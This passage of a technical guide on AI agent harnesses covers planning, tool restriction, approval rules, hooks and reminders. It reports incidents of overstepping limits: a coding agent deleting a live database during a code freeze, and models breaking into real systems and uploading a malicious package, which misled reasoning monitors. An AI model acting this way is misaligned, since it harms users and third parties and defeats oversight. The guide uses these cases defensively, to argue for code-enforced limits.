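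This is consistent with the advice to write leaner prompts. An agent may still notice a rule in a 500-line file, but it also acts on the other 499 lines, and each unnecessary one can add time and tokens. Contradictory instructions may have a similar effect. Anthropic found conflicting instructions about comments in its own employees' sessions, and reports that the model usually worked out what the user wanted but needed more reasoning to do so.

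Compliance did change over the course of a session. On average, the odds that a function had the comment fell by about 5.6% with each further function the agent wrote. Odds are the chance of compliance divided by the chance of non-compliance, so an agent that complies 95% of the time has odds of 19. After 15 further functions at the average rate of decline, the odds and the compliance rate $p$ would be

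$$19 \times 0.944^{15} \approx 8.0, \qquad p = \frac{8.0}{1 + 8.0} \approx 89\%$$

The 95% is only an illustration, since real compliance was much lower from the start. The decline also varied widely around the average, depending on the task. Compliance did not decline overall when the agent added a login system. When it built an analytics page, the odds of compliance fell by about 17% per function, which would lower compliance from 95% to 54% in the same example. The decline was also uneven within sessions. In those with at least one omission, the first typically came at the fourth function, and the agent often went back to complying afterwards.

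McMillan noticed this pattern only during the analysis and tested a single trivial rule, so the exact rate will not carry over to other instructions. The pattern is still a good reason not to rely on one sentence at the start of a long run. A reminder can repeat the rule during the run, and code can check it after every edit. If the rule is to put a comment at the top of each function, a short script that adds the comments would take less work than either and would never miss one.

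### How training affects obedience

The same instruction can also work better on one model than on another. With identical files, McMillan measured 68% compliance for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 55% for Claude Opus 4.6, the more capable model. This result covers one rule on one set of tasks, and McMillan does not explain the difference.

Models have to be trained to follow instructions, and other training can weaken this ability. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this happening in two coding models. Their last stage of training was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Poolside found that, unless earlier training explicitly taught instruction following, this stage tended to make the model stop following the rules in its system prompt, such as which tools it could use or how to format its output.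 In over half of the agentic tasks, the model received no reward because it had broken one of these rules before its code was evaluated.

To correct this, Poolside added rules to the system prompts of its coding tasks. Another model wrote several sets of rules for each task, and Poolside then produced example runs that solved the task and followed the rules. A separate judging model split each system prompt into individual requirements and scored the runs on each one. Training on these examples made the model better at following rules and raised the share of tasks it solved, although the report does not give the size of either gain.

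Poolside tracked the share of tasks solved separately from the share of instructions followed. Developers can do the same when they test a prompt on a new model by turning each standing instruction into a yes-or-no check and counting how often the agent passes it. If the new model solves more tasks but breaks a rule more often, the developer can keep the model and either reword the rule or enforce it in code.

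## Having the agent plan before it acts

A plan sets out the steps for one task, while standing instructions cover every task an agent does. Two early methods differ in how far ahead the model plans. ReAct (2022) has the model write out its reasoning before each action, so it plans one step at a time. Plan-and-Solve (2023) has the model write a complete plan before carrying it out. A developer can also choose something in between, such as a short plan that the agent revises when a step fails.

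### Forms a plan can take

| Form | How it works | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | The model writes a few sentences or a list before its first action. | Short tasks, where only the model needs to read the plan |
| To-do list | The agent keeps the list through a tool and marks each item when it finishes. | Long runs, because every update puts the remaining steps back at the end of the context |
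| File for approval | The agent writes the plan to a file and waits until a person accepts or edits it. | Expensive or irreversible work |
| Template | The developer fixes the stages, and the agent fills in the details. | Tasks of one kind that differ in their particulars |
| Prepared plans | The agent picks one of several plans that the developer wrote. | A few known procedures, where the hard part is telling which one applies |

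Templates and prepared plans, which Erik lists as options, give the agent the least freedom. Choosing among prepared plans is like routing in a workflow, but the agent still carries out the steps itself and can depart from them.

Approval works only if the plan shows the person what matters. A step like "Migrate the order data" could hide the deletion of a column, so the plan should name every action that the agent cannot undo. The harness should also keep the approved version and ask for approval again if the agent changes it, so that the agent doesn't carry out a plan the person never approved.

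### Switching from planning to execution

Suppose the online shop wants to change how its database links orders to customers. At present each order contains only the buyer's email address, and the shop wants it to contain a customer ID instead. Erik's framework switches an agent from planning to execution inside a tool call. With an approval step added, the switch would go like this:

1. The harness starts the agent in planning mode. The system prompt asks for a plan, and the agent has read-only tools plus one for reporting the plan.
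2. The agent examines the tables and the code that uses them.
3. The agent calls the reporting tool, with the plan as its argument.
4. The harness checks that the plan has all its required parts and shows it to a person. If the person rejects it, the objection goes back to the agent as the result of the tool call, and the agent keeps planning.
5. If the person accepts it, the harness changes the mode. It swaps in a system prompt for carrying out the plan, supplies the tools that can change the database, and shortens or removes the planning history.
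6. On the next call, the model reads the plan under its new instructions and begins the first step.

The reporting tool gives the harness a definite signal that the plan is finished. If the agent wrote its plan as text instead, the harness would have to infer whether it was finished.

Switching from planning to acting has two drawbacks. If the system prompt and tools change, the next call doesn't get the prompt cache's discount. The agent also loses any finding that the harness removes from the history, so the plan should record the facts that later steps need, such as which files use the old column. Some developers use a stronger model for planning mode. One agent should normally plan the whole of a task like this, because the success rate tends to fall when several agents each plan some of the dependent steps.

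### Keeping intermediate goals in view

Without a plan, the model has to choose each action based on a goal that may be 30 steps away, so many actions seem equally reasonable. A plan adds intermediate goals that rule out more of these actions.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) tested planning on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks on websites built to resemble real ones. An agent using Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck midway in 48% of its runs, typically repeating the same few actions. The researchers therefore had the model split each task into subgoals. For a request to open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, the subgoals were to log in, go to the list, review it and open the first item.

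At every step, the agent then checks which subgoals it has achieved, whether it has finished the current one, and which remain. It records the results as a checklist, such as [1, 1, 0, 0], and uses this to choose its next action.

The checklist raised success from 23.0% to 32.1%, or from about 38 tasks to 53. The share of runs that got stuck fell to 40%, while the share that stopped with a wrong answer rose from 9.5% to 12.0%. Success on GitLab tasks rose from 30% to 50%, but the agent solved one fewer of the 19 Reddit tasks.

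Some of the gain may come from extra thinking rather than from the checklist. When Wang and colleagues capped the agent's thinking tokens at each step, success rose from about 24% with a cap of 256 to 32.5% with 8,192, while the time per step rose from about 6.5 seconds to 19. With a cap of 16,384, success fell back to about 26%. When the model set its own amount of thinking, success was 32.1% at 16.7 seconds per step.

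The same paper reports a much larger improvement for the open model Gemma 3 12B, from 6.4% to 43.0%, which came from training. Most of the gain came from training Gemma to imitate example runs, which raised it to 30.9%. Reinforcement learning with extra rewards for progress through the subgoals then raised it to 43.0%, compared with 35.1% for an earlier reinforcement learning method. A developer who adds a checklist to a model without training it further should expect something closer to the Gemini result.

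The subgoals worked better as a measure of progress than as a requirement. When the trained Gemma agent completed every subgoal, it succeeded 79% of the time, but only 60% of its successful runs completed every subgoal. A harness that required the agent to complete every subgoal before finishing would have blocked the other 40%.

### Naming the current subgoal

A plan can be in the agent's context without having much effect. *SGG-REFLACT* (Jung and Jung, 2026) separates having a plan from using it. The method builds on ReflAct, in which the agent compares its situation with the final goal before every action. It adds one model call at the start to divide the task into four subgoals. At each turn, the agent names the active subgoal, writes a sentence on where it stands, and then acts.

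They compared three versions on ScienceWorld, a text game with 211 science tasks, using the small model Llama 3.1 8B:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Compare with the final goal, no plan | 25.6% |
| Compare with the final goal, plan in the context | 27.5% |
| Compare with the active subgoal, plan in the context | 33.6% |

Adding the plan gained only 1.9 points, or four tasks. With one run per task, that could easily be chance. Having the agent refer to the plan each turn gained another 6.1 points. The method also made the agent attempt fewer impossible actions. In the last third of each run, the game rejected 71% of actions without subgoals and 50% with them.

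GPT-4o, the larger model, gained 8.5 points on ScienceWorld but less than one point on a set of household tasks, where it already succeeded about 90% of the time. Both models are old, and a current model may keep track of its progress without being told to.

For tasks such as melting a substance, some plans contained a subgoal like "change its state to liquid", which restates the task without mentioning heat. Telling the planner to name the required operation raised GPT-4o's success on these tasks by up to 16.7 points. A planner that searched through many candidate plans, using up to 42 model calls per task, did worse than the single-call planner in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, because the model checked whether the steps looked sensible but could not detect that an essential one was missing.

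### Whether agents follow the plan

Nothing forces an agent to follow a plan in its context, and coding agents do so unevenly. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent, with four models. SWE-agent's standard plan for a bug report is to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

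They scored each run on three measures: the share of planned phases that appear ($P$), the share that appear in the right order ($O$), and how far the run keeps to planned phases ($F$). The overall score is the geometric mean:

$$\text{compliance} = (P \times O \times F)^{1/3}$$

An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has completed two of the four phases, in order, with nothing extra. Its score is $(0.5 \times 0.5 \times 1)^{1/3}$, or 0.63.

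Departing from the plan is sometimes reasonable. GPT-5 mini often skipped the step of reproducing the bug when the bug was easy, and followed the plan more closely when it was hard. In some other runs, following the plan caused the failure, because the agent wrote an incorrect test to reproduce the bug and then kept changing the code to pass it.

All four models still solved more bugs with the standard plan than without one. The difference was small for GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, which followed much the same procedure without being told. Changes to the plan had these effects:

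- **Removing the reproduction phase** generally did more harm than removing the whole plan. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small reproduced bugs more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left this phase out.
- **Running the existing tests first** lowered success for DeepSeek-V3, apparently because the long test output drew the agent into fixing the test environment.
- **Adding a summary at the end** made little difference to three of the four models.
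- **Repeating the plan every five steps** raised success for all four.

The results for the fourth model, DeepSeek-R1, overstate the harm of incomplete plans. When the plan left out the reproduction phase, the model wrote malformed tool calls in 349 of 497 tasks, which has little to do with how it reasoned about the bug. The other results still show that a developer who writes a plan should include the steps the agent would have taken anyway, since leaving them out can make the agent less likely to take them.

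### How often to replan

An agent makes its first plan when it knows least about the task. The longer it follows that plan, the more likely it is that something has changed or that an early guess was wrong. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, call this plan drift. They describe the decision to replan as a comparison between a benefit and a cost:

$$A_{plan} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_{new}) - V(c_t, p_{old})\right]$$

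$$C_{plan} = C_{tokens} + C_{latency} + C_{noise}$$

$V$ is the reward the agent can expect from context $c_t$ if it follows a given plan, so $A_{plan}$ is the expected improvement from writing a new one. The cost includes the tokens, the delay and $C_{noise}$, the harm from changing course. In the model, $C_{noise}$ rises when the agent replans more often and falls when its plans are better, so an agent that plans badly should replan less often. Nobody can calculate these quantities during a real run, but the model shows why neither extreme is likely to be best.

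Paglieri and colleagues varied the frequency in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers materials and makes tools. These are averages over 100 games with Llama 3.3 70B:

| When the agent plans | Reward | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |

Planning every four steps earned the highest reward, 10% more than never planning, but used about 20 times as many output tokens. Planning at every step used over three times as many tokens as planning every four steps and lost most of the gain in reward. In a second game, where the agent searched a network for a target, planning at every step also led to the most backtracking. The best interval varied with the model and the game.

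When the researchers told models to plan only when necessary, the models tended to plan either always or never. Training worked better. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on examples and then with rewards, decided when to plan and scored 0.387 with 1,714 tokens. It could also follow plans that people wrote for it. It never found diamonds, the hardest goal in the game, on its own, but with human plans it succeeded after about 20 attempts.

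### A database migration

The shop's agent has reported this plan, and a person has approved it:

1. Back up the database.
2. Add an empty customer ID column to the orders table.
3. Fill the column by matching the email address on each order to a customer account.
4. Change the shop's code to use the new column.
5. Delete the email column from the orders table.

At step three, the agent finds that 4% of orders have no matching account because the buyers checked out as guests. Step five would delete the email address, which is the only link to the buyer for those orders.

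The table compares three policies, assuming that the run takes 40 model calls and each plan takes 300 tokens.

| Policy | What happens after the discovery | Tokens spent on plans | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan | The agent continues, and deletes the guests' addresses unless it notices the conflict itself. | 300 | It acts on an assumption that is no longer true. |
| Replan every turn | The next plan can drop the deletion. | 12,000 | It changes the design halfway, for example by starting a separate table after updating half the code. |
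| Replan on a trigger | A failed check after step three sends the agent back to planning mode. | 600 | It misses a problem that no check covers. |

Replanning on a trigger suits this task best. It requires a plan that states what each step assumes and how to test it. Step five assumes that every order has a customer ID, so after step three the harness can count the orders without one. If there are any, the harness takes away the tools that change the database and asks for a new plan. The shop has to decide what to do about guest orders, so the agent should put the options to a person before it continues.

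Other useful triggers are a repeated action, a new request from the user and an irreversible next step. Code can detect all three if the plan marks its irreversible steps, and using code is more dependable than asking the model to notice when its plan is out of date.

Paglieri and colleagues note that detailed plans give clearer guidance than general ones but are more easily put out of date by small changes. The agent can therefore plan the next step or two in detail and describe later steps by their intended result. For example, the step "Remove the email column once nothing depends on it" would still have been valid after the discovery about guest orders.

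### Revising a plan without breaking it

After an agent notices that its plan has failed, it needs a new plan that still meets all the old requirements. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 307 household tasks. Each task had hidden constraints, on average about 20 on what was available and 22 on what the user would accept. The agent learned of a constraint only by proposing a plan that broke it, and then had to revise the plan. For example, an agent that proposed ironing a suit might learn that there was no iron, or that the user disliked tools that produce high heat.

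The best of ten models, GPT-5, succeeded on 67.75% of the tasks. To succeed, a model had to produce a plan that broke no constraints and scored at least 4 out of 5 from model judges on feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended with a plan that broke no constraints in 91% of tasks but succeeded in only 35%, since many of its plans were too weak to accomplish the task.

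Listing all the known constraints in the context at every turn raised the share of plans that satisfied them by about 5 to 15%, but it raised overall success by less than 3% for three of the four models in this test. Forgetting constraints was therefore only a small part of the difficulty. The list takes few tokens and is still worth including when breaking a constraint would be serious, but including it isn't enough to produce a good idea that fits the constraints.

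Feedback on quality had the opposite effect. When the models were told which quality scores were too low and revised their plans, success rose by about 10%, but the share of plans that met all the constraints fell by roughly 20% for two models and 40% for the other two. The models often fixed a low score by breaking a constraint they had already met. After any revision, the harness should therefore repeat every check, including those the plan had already passed.

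In this test, user preferences caused more failures than missing tools did. A person who reviews a plan before work starts can raise those preferences early. However, the test used simulated users, and the agents only wrote plans and did not carry them out.

### When planning is wasted effort

Planning does little for tasks that need only one or two steps. Some ScienceWorld tasks about animal lifespans needed just two actions in order, but Jung and Jung's planner still wrote four subgoals. The agent succeeded 53.3% of the time with the subgoals and 66.7% without them. The library assistant from the first section would also gain nothing from planning how to list a user's books.

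A separate plan is also unnecessary when the model already works in the right order. In the network search game, Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse when it planned often than when it never planned or planned about once at the start. A developer can check whether the planning step is needed by running the baseline tests with and without it.

Steps that the developer can put in code don't need a plan either. If the agent can quickly test and undo an attempt, trying the most likely fix may take less work than planning for it. The shop's migration does need a plan because its fifth step deletes data that the shop may need, and restoring that data would take far more work than writing a plan of a few hundred tokens.

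## Limiting and changing the agent's tools

An agent can depart from a plan, even an approved one, but it cannot use a tool that the harness will not run. If $A_t$ is the set of tools allowed at turn $t$, the tool output in the first section's equations becomes

$$o_t = \begin{cases} E(k_t, x_t) & \text{if } k_t \in A_t \\ \text{a refusal} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An instruction works only if it influences the model's choice. This check runs after the model has chosen, so the same choice gets the same result regardless of the model's context or reasoning.

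General tools such as a shell weaken the guarantee. A shell runs any command on a computer, so it can do the work of many tools that the developer has removed. An agent without a tool for deleting files can still delete them from a shell, and it can change a database if it finds the password. A developer who allows a shell therefore has to limit what it can reach, for example with a sandbox and a read-only database account.

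### Limits that exist only in the prompt

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and repeatedly told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records of more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only text in the conversation, and the agent's connection to the live database still allowed deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan without changing anything. With separate databases, an agent that ignores a freeze can damage only the development copy.

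A prompt can also describe a limit that doesn't exist. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Every prompt said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository of Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the test network could reach it.

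Anthropic considers the models' behavior misaligned and believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Developers can test the isolation before each run with a script in the agent's environment that tries to reach an outside address, and they can set the harness not to start if the script connects. The Opus 4.7 case is also a reason to remove access that a task doesn't need, since an agent may assume it is allowed to use whatever it can reach.

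### A small fixed set

The simplest way to limit an agent is to give it few tools and keep them the same throughout the run. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (January 2026) warns that an agent with 15 to 20 or more tools uses significant context and attention to understand its options. It adds that such thresholds will shift as models improve. Anthropic's current documentation, *Tool search tool*, says that tool selection gets worse beyond 30 to 50 tools. OpenAI's *Function calling* makes a soft suggestion to offer fewer than 20 at the start of a turn. None of the three guides gives the measurements behind its number.

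Studies have found mixed results on whether models choose tools less accurately when they have more of them. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the model picked the right tool for 92.4% of requests with 15 tools, but only 78.2% with 640. *ToolDreamer* (2025) found that GPT-4.1 stayed about as accurate from 10 tools to 128, the most its provider allowed. The smaller model Qwen3 also stayed about as accurate up to 50 tools, when their descriptions filled its context window.

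The kind of tools on the list probably explains part of this difference. *ToolDreamer* added irrelevant tools at random, and these are easier to ignore than tools that resemble the right one. A model that needs to book a flight can easily ignore a weather tool, for example. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026), a search picked the most promising tools for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose the right one 87.1% of the time when it always saw five tools, and 93.1% of the time when it saw shorter lists that varied in length. The gap was wider when the right tool was on the list but the search had not ranked it first. In those cases, the model chose correctly 60.9% of the time with five tools and 76.8% with the shorter lists. So even five tools can be too many if they are close alternatives.

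*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) likewise identifies confusable options as the main cause of declining accuracy, although it studied skills (packaged instructions that an agent can load) rather than tools. *From REST to MCP* (2025) cites an earlier finding that performance drops by 7% to 85% as the tool catalog grows. Because that range is so wide, the number of tools alone is a poor predictor of how a particular agent will perform.

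A developer should look for tools that are easy to confuse before worrying about how many tools the agent has. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of two tools named "notification-send-user" and "notification-send-channel". The developer could merge them into one tool with a required field for the type of recipient.

Good tool design can also rule out some wrong calls. OpenAI recommends combining tools that the agent always calls in sequence, and leaving out any argument whose value the code already has. It also warns against a light switch tool with separate "on" and "off" settings, because the model could set both to true. A few sample calls in the tool's description can help when the right arguments depend on a company's conventions. In Anthropic's internal tests, adding sample calls raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72%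 to 90%.

### Searching for tools on demand

Some agents need far more than 20 tools, often because they connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of offering tools to models. Anthropic describes a setup with five such services and 58 tools, whose descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the agent does any work. Before dividing the tools among specialist agents, Anthropic recommends trying tool search, which works like this:

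1. The developer sends every tool description to the provider but marks most of them as deferred.
2. The context starts with only the search tool and the three to five tools that the agent uses most.
3. When the agent needs something else, it searches the catalog, and the provider returns up to five matches by default.
4. The provider inserts the full descriptions of those tools at that point in the conversation, and the agent can call them from then on.

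According to Anthropic's January guidance, having the agent search for tools on demand can cut token use by up to 85%. In the company's own example, the context before any work began shrank from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700, or by 89%. These savings are on the initial context, so a long run that mostly reads search results or files will save a smaller share. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) reports a similar effect in OpenDev, an open-source coding agent. External tool descriptions had used up to 40% of the context before the user's first message, and searching on demand reduced this to under 5%.

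Tool search can also improve accuracy. In Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, it raised Claude Opus 4's score from 49% to 74% and Opus 4.5's from 79.5% to 88.1%. The newer model gained less because it already scored higher with the full list of tools, so current models may gain even less.

However, if the search doesn't return the right tool, the agent may conclude that it cannot do the task. In *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, lists of varying length included 16.7% of the tools that the search ranked sixth to twentieth, all of which a list of five would leave out. Developers can make tools easier to find by describing them in users' words and by listing the available categories in the system prompt. Anthropic considers search unnecessary when there are fewer than ten tools or when every request uses all of them.

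Tool search also doesn't restrict which tools an agent can use. An agent that can search for the payment tool can load it and call it. In OpenDev, the agent doesn't have to search, because calling an external tool by its full name loads it. A developer who wants to keep a tool from an agent has to leave it out of the catalog or have the harness refuse the call.

### A different set for each stage

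An agent may need a tool at one stage of a run that would be dangerous at another. Editing the list of tools when the stage changes would solve this, but it prevents reuse of the prompt cache. Anthropic's *Tool use with prompt caching* explains that the cached text starts with the tool descriptions, followed by the system prompt and then the messages. A change to any description therefore invalidates the whole cache.

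Changing an agent's tools during a run can make its input more expensive. *Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), which draws on experience building the general-purpose agent Manus, reports that cached input for Claude Sonnet cost $0.30 per million tokens at the time, compared with $3 for uncached input. At those prices, changing one tool description in a context of 60,000 tokens would have raised the input cost of the next call from about 2 cents to 18, because the input would no longer be cached. Ji also found that when a tool was removed but earlier steps still referred to it, the model sometimes wrote malformed calls or invented actions. Ji's team therefore avoids adding or removing tools during a run unless absolutely necessary.

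Designers have several alternatives:

| Method | What the model can do | Effect on the cache |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the tool | Read its description but not write a call to it | None |
| Send an allowed list with each request | Read all descriptions but call only the listed tools | None with OpenAI's setting |
| Refuse the call in the harness | Request any tool, but get an error for a forbidden one | None |
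| Add tools at the end of the context | Call them from that point on | None, unless the developer later removes one |
| Give the stage to a sub-agent | Use only the sub-agent's tools | None for the main agent |

With masking, the harness prevents the model from choosing any next token that would lead to a forbidden tool. Manus makes this easier by giving related tools the same prefix, such as "browser_" or "shell_". The harness can write the start of a call up to the prefix, so the model can only choose a tool from that group. This requires some control over how the model generates text. For its own models, OpenAI offers a setting called allowed_tools, which restricts calls without changing the cached list. Anthropic has a similar setting for forcing or preventing tool calls, but changing it invalidates the cached messages while leaving the tools and system prompt cached.

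The harness can refuse forbidden tool calls with any model. Each refusal uses an extra turn, so the error should explain what has to happen first. Adding a tool is easier than removing one. OpenAI's *Tool search* describes how to add tools at a chosen point in the conversation without disturbing the cache, but removing one afterwards breaks the cache from that point on.

Claude Code handles the switch to planning in the opposite way from OpenDev. According to Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code keeps every tool on the list in planning mode and sends the agent an instruction to explore without editing files. Keeping the tool list the same protects the cache. The switch is also a tool, so the agent can start planning on its own when a problem looks hard. The instruction alone can't prevent an edit, so a developer who copies this design should also have the harness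 refuse edits until planning ends.

OpenDev starts a planning sub-agent whose tools are read-only, except that it can write the plan to a file. The plan includes the files to change, the steps, the risks and how to verify the result. The user then approves it or sends it back. In an earlier version, the main agent switched itself into and out of a read-only mode, but it sometimes failed to switch back and a person had to step in.

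Bui advises developers to "make unsafe tools invisible, not blocked", because a model that knows about a tool can try it, argue for an exception or look for a gap in the rules. A developer can follow this advice and still mask other tools rather than remove them, as Ji prefers. A tool that the agent should never use can be left out from the start, which doesn't affect the cache. A tool that it will need later can stay on the list while the harness refuses calls to it until then. Arguing for an exception can't change a refusal that comes from a fixed rule in code, but it can influence a decision made by a person or another model.

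### A refund agent in four stages

The online shop can divide each refund that its agent handles into four stages:

| Stage | Tools the harness will run | Errors that become impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Verify the customer, list that customer's orders, select an order | Opening another customer's orders, or paying before selecting an order |
| Check | Read the selected order, look up the return, calculate the refund | Paying for a late return, or making up an amount |
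| Approve | Show the refund to the customer, send a large refund to staff | Approving its own refund, or changing the amount after approval |
| Pay | Submit the approved refund | Paying the wrong customer, order or amount, or paying twice |

The agent chooses its steps within a stage, but code determines when the stage ends. For example, the check stage ends when the calculation tool has found the order eligible and stored an amount. In the approve stage, the harness should require the customer to click a button to confirm, rather than rely on the agent's report that the customer agreed.

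The payment tool takes no arguments. The shop's code supplies the order number and the amount, and it marks the refund as paid so that a second call does nothing. OpenAI uses almost the same example, a refund function that gets the order number from the program. The agent can't refund the wrong order, refund the wrong amount or pay twice as long as the shop's code is correct, and the shop can test that code once instead of checking every conversation.

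Suppose the agent calls the payment tool during the check stage because the customer is impatient. The harness blocks the call and returns the message "No approved refund for this order. Calculate the amount first". The failed call uses one turn, and the agent continues from there.

Two more tools should be available at every stage, one for handing the case to staff and one for returning to an earlier stage. Without them, the agent could get stuck, as happened in OpenDev's early planning mode. Going back should cancel any approval. Otherwise, the agent could get one order approved and then select another. This makes eleven tools, few enough to keep all their descriptions in the context for the whole run.

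The stages cannot prevent every mistake. A customer who bought the same shirt twice may want a refund for the second order, but the agent could select the first. Both orders belong to the right customer, so every check passes. The customer might notice the wrong date when asked to confirm, which is a good reason to show the date as well as the amount.

### Approval rules, blocking hooks and OpenDev's layers

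Some tools are safe in one case and harmful in another, so instead of the developer allowing or removing the whole tool, the harness can decide whether to allow each call. Depending on its approval setting, OpenDev asks the user about every call, asks only about calls that might change something, or approves everything. More specific rules can match an exact command, the beginning of a command or a pattern. A few built-in rules block certain commands, such as one that deletes the whole disk, and no user setting can turn these rules off.

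Bui warns that users who must approve the same operations in every session eventually approve everything, so OpenDev saves their decisions. But a saved rule can easily be too broad. For example, a rule that allows any command beginning with "git", a common tool for managing versions of code, also allows "git push", which sends changes to a shared copy of the code. The agent also needs to be prevented from editing the saved rules, or it could grant itself permission.

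A model can approve some actions in place of a person, but the agent may mislead it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on three of the cybersecurity incidents, the monitors that read the model's reasoning missed the attack by Mythos 5 because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. The checks that Claude Code uses to block dangerous actions would have stopped two of the three incidents. An approving model should therefore judge the tool call and its target, and shouldn't accept the agent's explanation as evidence that the action is safe.

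A blocking hook controls tool calls without relying on a model's judgment. Before a tool call, OpenDev sends the tool's name and arguments to a script written by the user. The script can allow the call, block it or change its arguments, for example by adding an option that makes a command only show what it would do. Neither the prompt nor the approval settings can override a block.

The refund agent's payment tool already checks the amount, so the agent doesn't need a hook for this. A hook is more useful when the shop cannot change the tool, for example because a payment company provides it. The hook can compare the order and the amount with the approved refund and block the call if either differs. If the hook crashes, the harness should also block the call.

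OpenDev combines these methods in five layers:

1. **Instructions** in the prompt set out safety rules, such as reading a file before editing it.
2. **Tool lists** restrict the planner and other sub-agents to the tools that their work requires.
3. **Approval rules** allow a call, refuse it or ask the user.
4. **Checks inside the tools** block dangerous commands, stop commands that run too long, and reject an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it.
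5. **Hooks** apply the user's own rules before a call runs.

Bui describes the layers as independent, so that a failure in one leaves the others working. This is true of a bug in the code, but several layers can also miss the same dangerous command. The approval rules and the checks on shell commands both flag commands partly by how they are written, so a rule against a particular deletion command won't match a short Python program that deletes the same files.

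OpenDev therefore also saves a snapshot of the project whenever a step changes files, so that the user can undo damage that none of the layers prevented. A snapshot cannot restore a database on another server or reverse a refund. To limit that kind of damage, the shop has to restrict the account that the agent's tools use, for example with a daily maximum on refunds that the payment company enforces.

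## Changing instructions, model and settings during a run

With limited tools, an agent still has many choices, and it makes them partly based on its instructions. McMillan's coding sessions showed that an agent can follow an instruction less reliably as it works. Four methods deliver instructions later, closer to the decisions they concern.

| Method | What triggers it | Where the text goes | Main weakness |
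|---|---|---|---|
| Stage-specific system prompt | The run enters a new stage | The start of the context | The change loses the prompt cache |
| Skill | The agent asks for it | The conversation, at that point | The agent may not realize that it needs the skill |
| Reminder | Code detects an event | The end of the context | The agent may ignore it, or get it too early |
| Advising hook | The agent requests a tool call or finishes a response | The feedback on that call or response | It covers only mistakes that the developer foresaw |

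### Prompts for each stage and skills on demand

OpenDev builds its system prompt from separate text files, each with a condition and a priority. The harness drops every file whose condition is false, sorts the rest by priority and joins them. For example, the prompt omits the rules for committing code when the agent is working in a folder without Git. Planning has its own prompt, and so does an optional thinking step, in which a model reasons without access to tools before the agent acts. The thinking prompt omits most guidance on using tools to avoid pushing the model to act too soon.

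The unchanging text comes first and makes up 80 to 90% of the prompt. Bui estimates that caching cuts the input cost of this part by about 88%. Changing the rest of the prompt during a run still loses the discount on the conversation that follows it, so the best time to change it is at a stage boundary where the harness shortens the history anyway. At other times, the harness can add the new instructions as a message at the end of the conversation.

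With skills, the agent decides what to load. OpenDev starts with only each skill's name and a description that begins with "Use when". When the agent asks for a skill, the harness adds the full instructions to the conversation. The online shop could have a skill for damaged deliveries, with the description "Use when an item arrived broken" and a page on photos and courier claims. Thirty such pages of 1,500 tokens each would add 45,000 tokens to every call, while thirty descriptions of 30 tokens each add 900.

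An agent that doesn't recognize a damaged delivery won't read the page about it, so a rule that the agent must not miss should also be in the system prompt or code. OpenDev loads each skill at most once per session to avoid duplicates. A developer who copies this limit should allow a second load after compaction, since the summary may have dropped the skill's instructions.

### One reminder from trigger to effect

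Bui describes an agent whose system prompt tells it to run the tests after every edit. It does so for the first few turns but has stopped running them after 20 tool calls. Such lapses appeared consistently in sessions of more than 15 tool calls. OpenDev therefore checks for eight kinds of event, including a failed tool call that the agent doesn't retry, five or more reads in a row, and an attempt to finish with items left on the to-do list.

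Suppose the agent has fixed a bug but has not yet run the tests, which are the last item on its list:

1. The agent writes a closing message with no tool call, which would normally end the loop.
2. The harness checks the to-do list and finds the unfinished item.
3. It takes the reminder for unfinished work from a file of templates and inserts the item's name.
4. It checks a counter, because this reminder may appear at most twice in a run.
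5. It adds the reminder to the end of the context as a user message and calls the model again.
6. The model reads the reminder as the latest message and runs the tests.

If the agent tries to stop a third time, the harness lets it. Without such caps, some reminders appeared on every turn, and the agent kept responding to them instead of working. More specific reminders also helped. OpenDev first used a general "try again" message after errors but now has separate reminders for six types of error. After a failed edit, for example, the agent gets a reminder that the file has changed and that it should reread the file before retrying.

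Bui reports noticeably higher compliance with reminders sent as user messages than with those sent as system messages. Bui suggests that a model treats a recent user message as something that needs a response, and a system message as background. However, the paper gives no compliance rates or number of runs for this comparison, and Bui acknowledges that it lacks systematic quantitative evaluation. In the paper's account of error recovery, the harness even sends its guidance as a system message. Developers should therefore test both message types with their own model. They should also label reminders sent as user messages as coming from the harness, because a refund agent might otherwise mistake one for the customer's consent.

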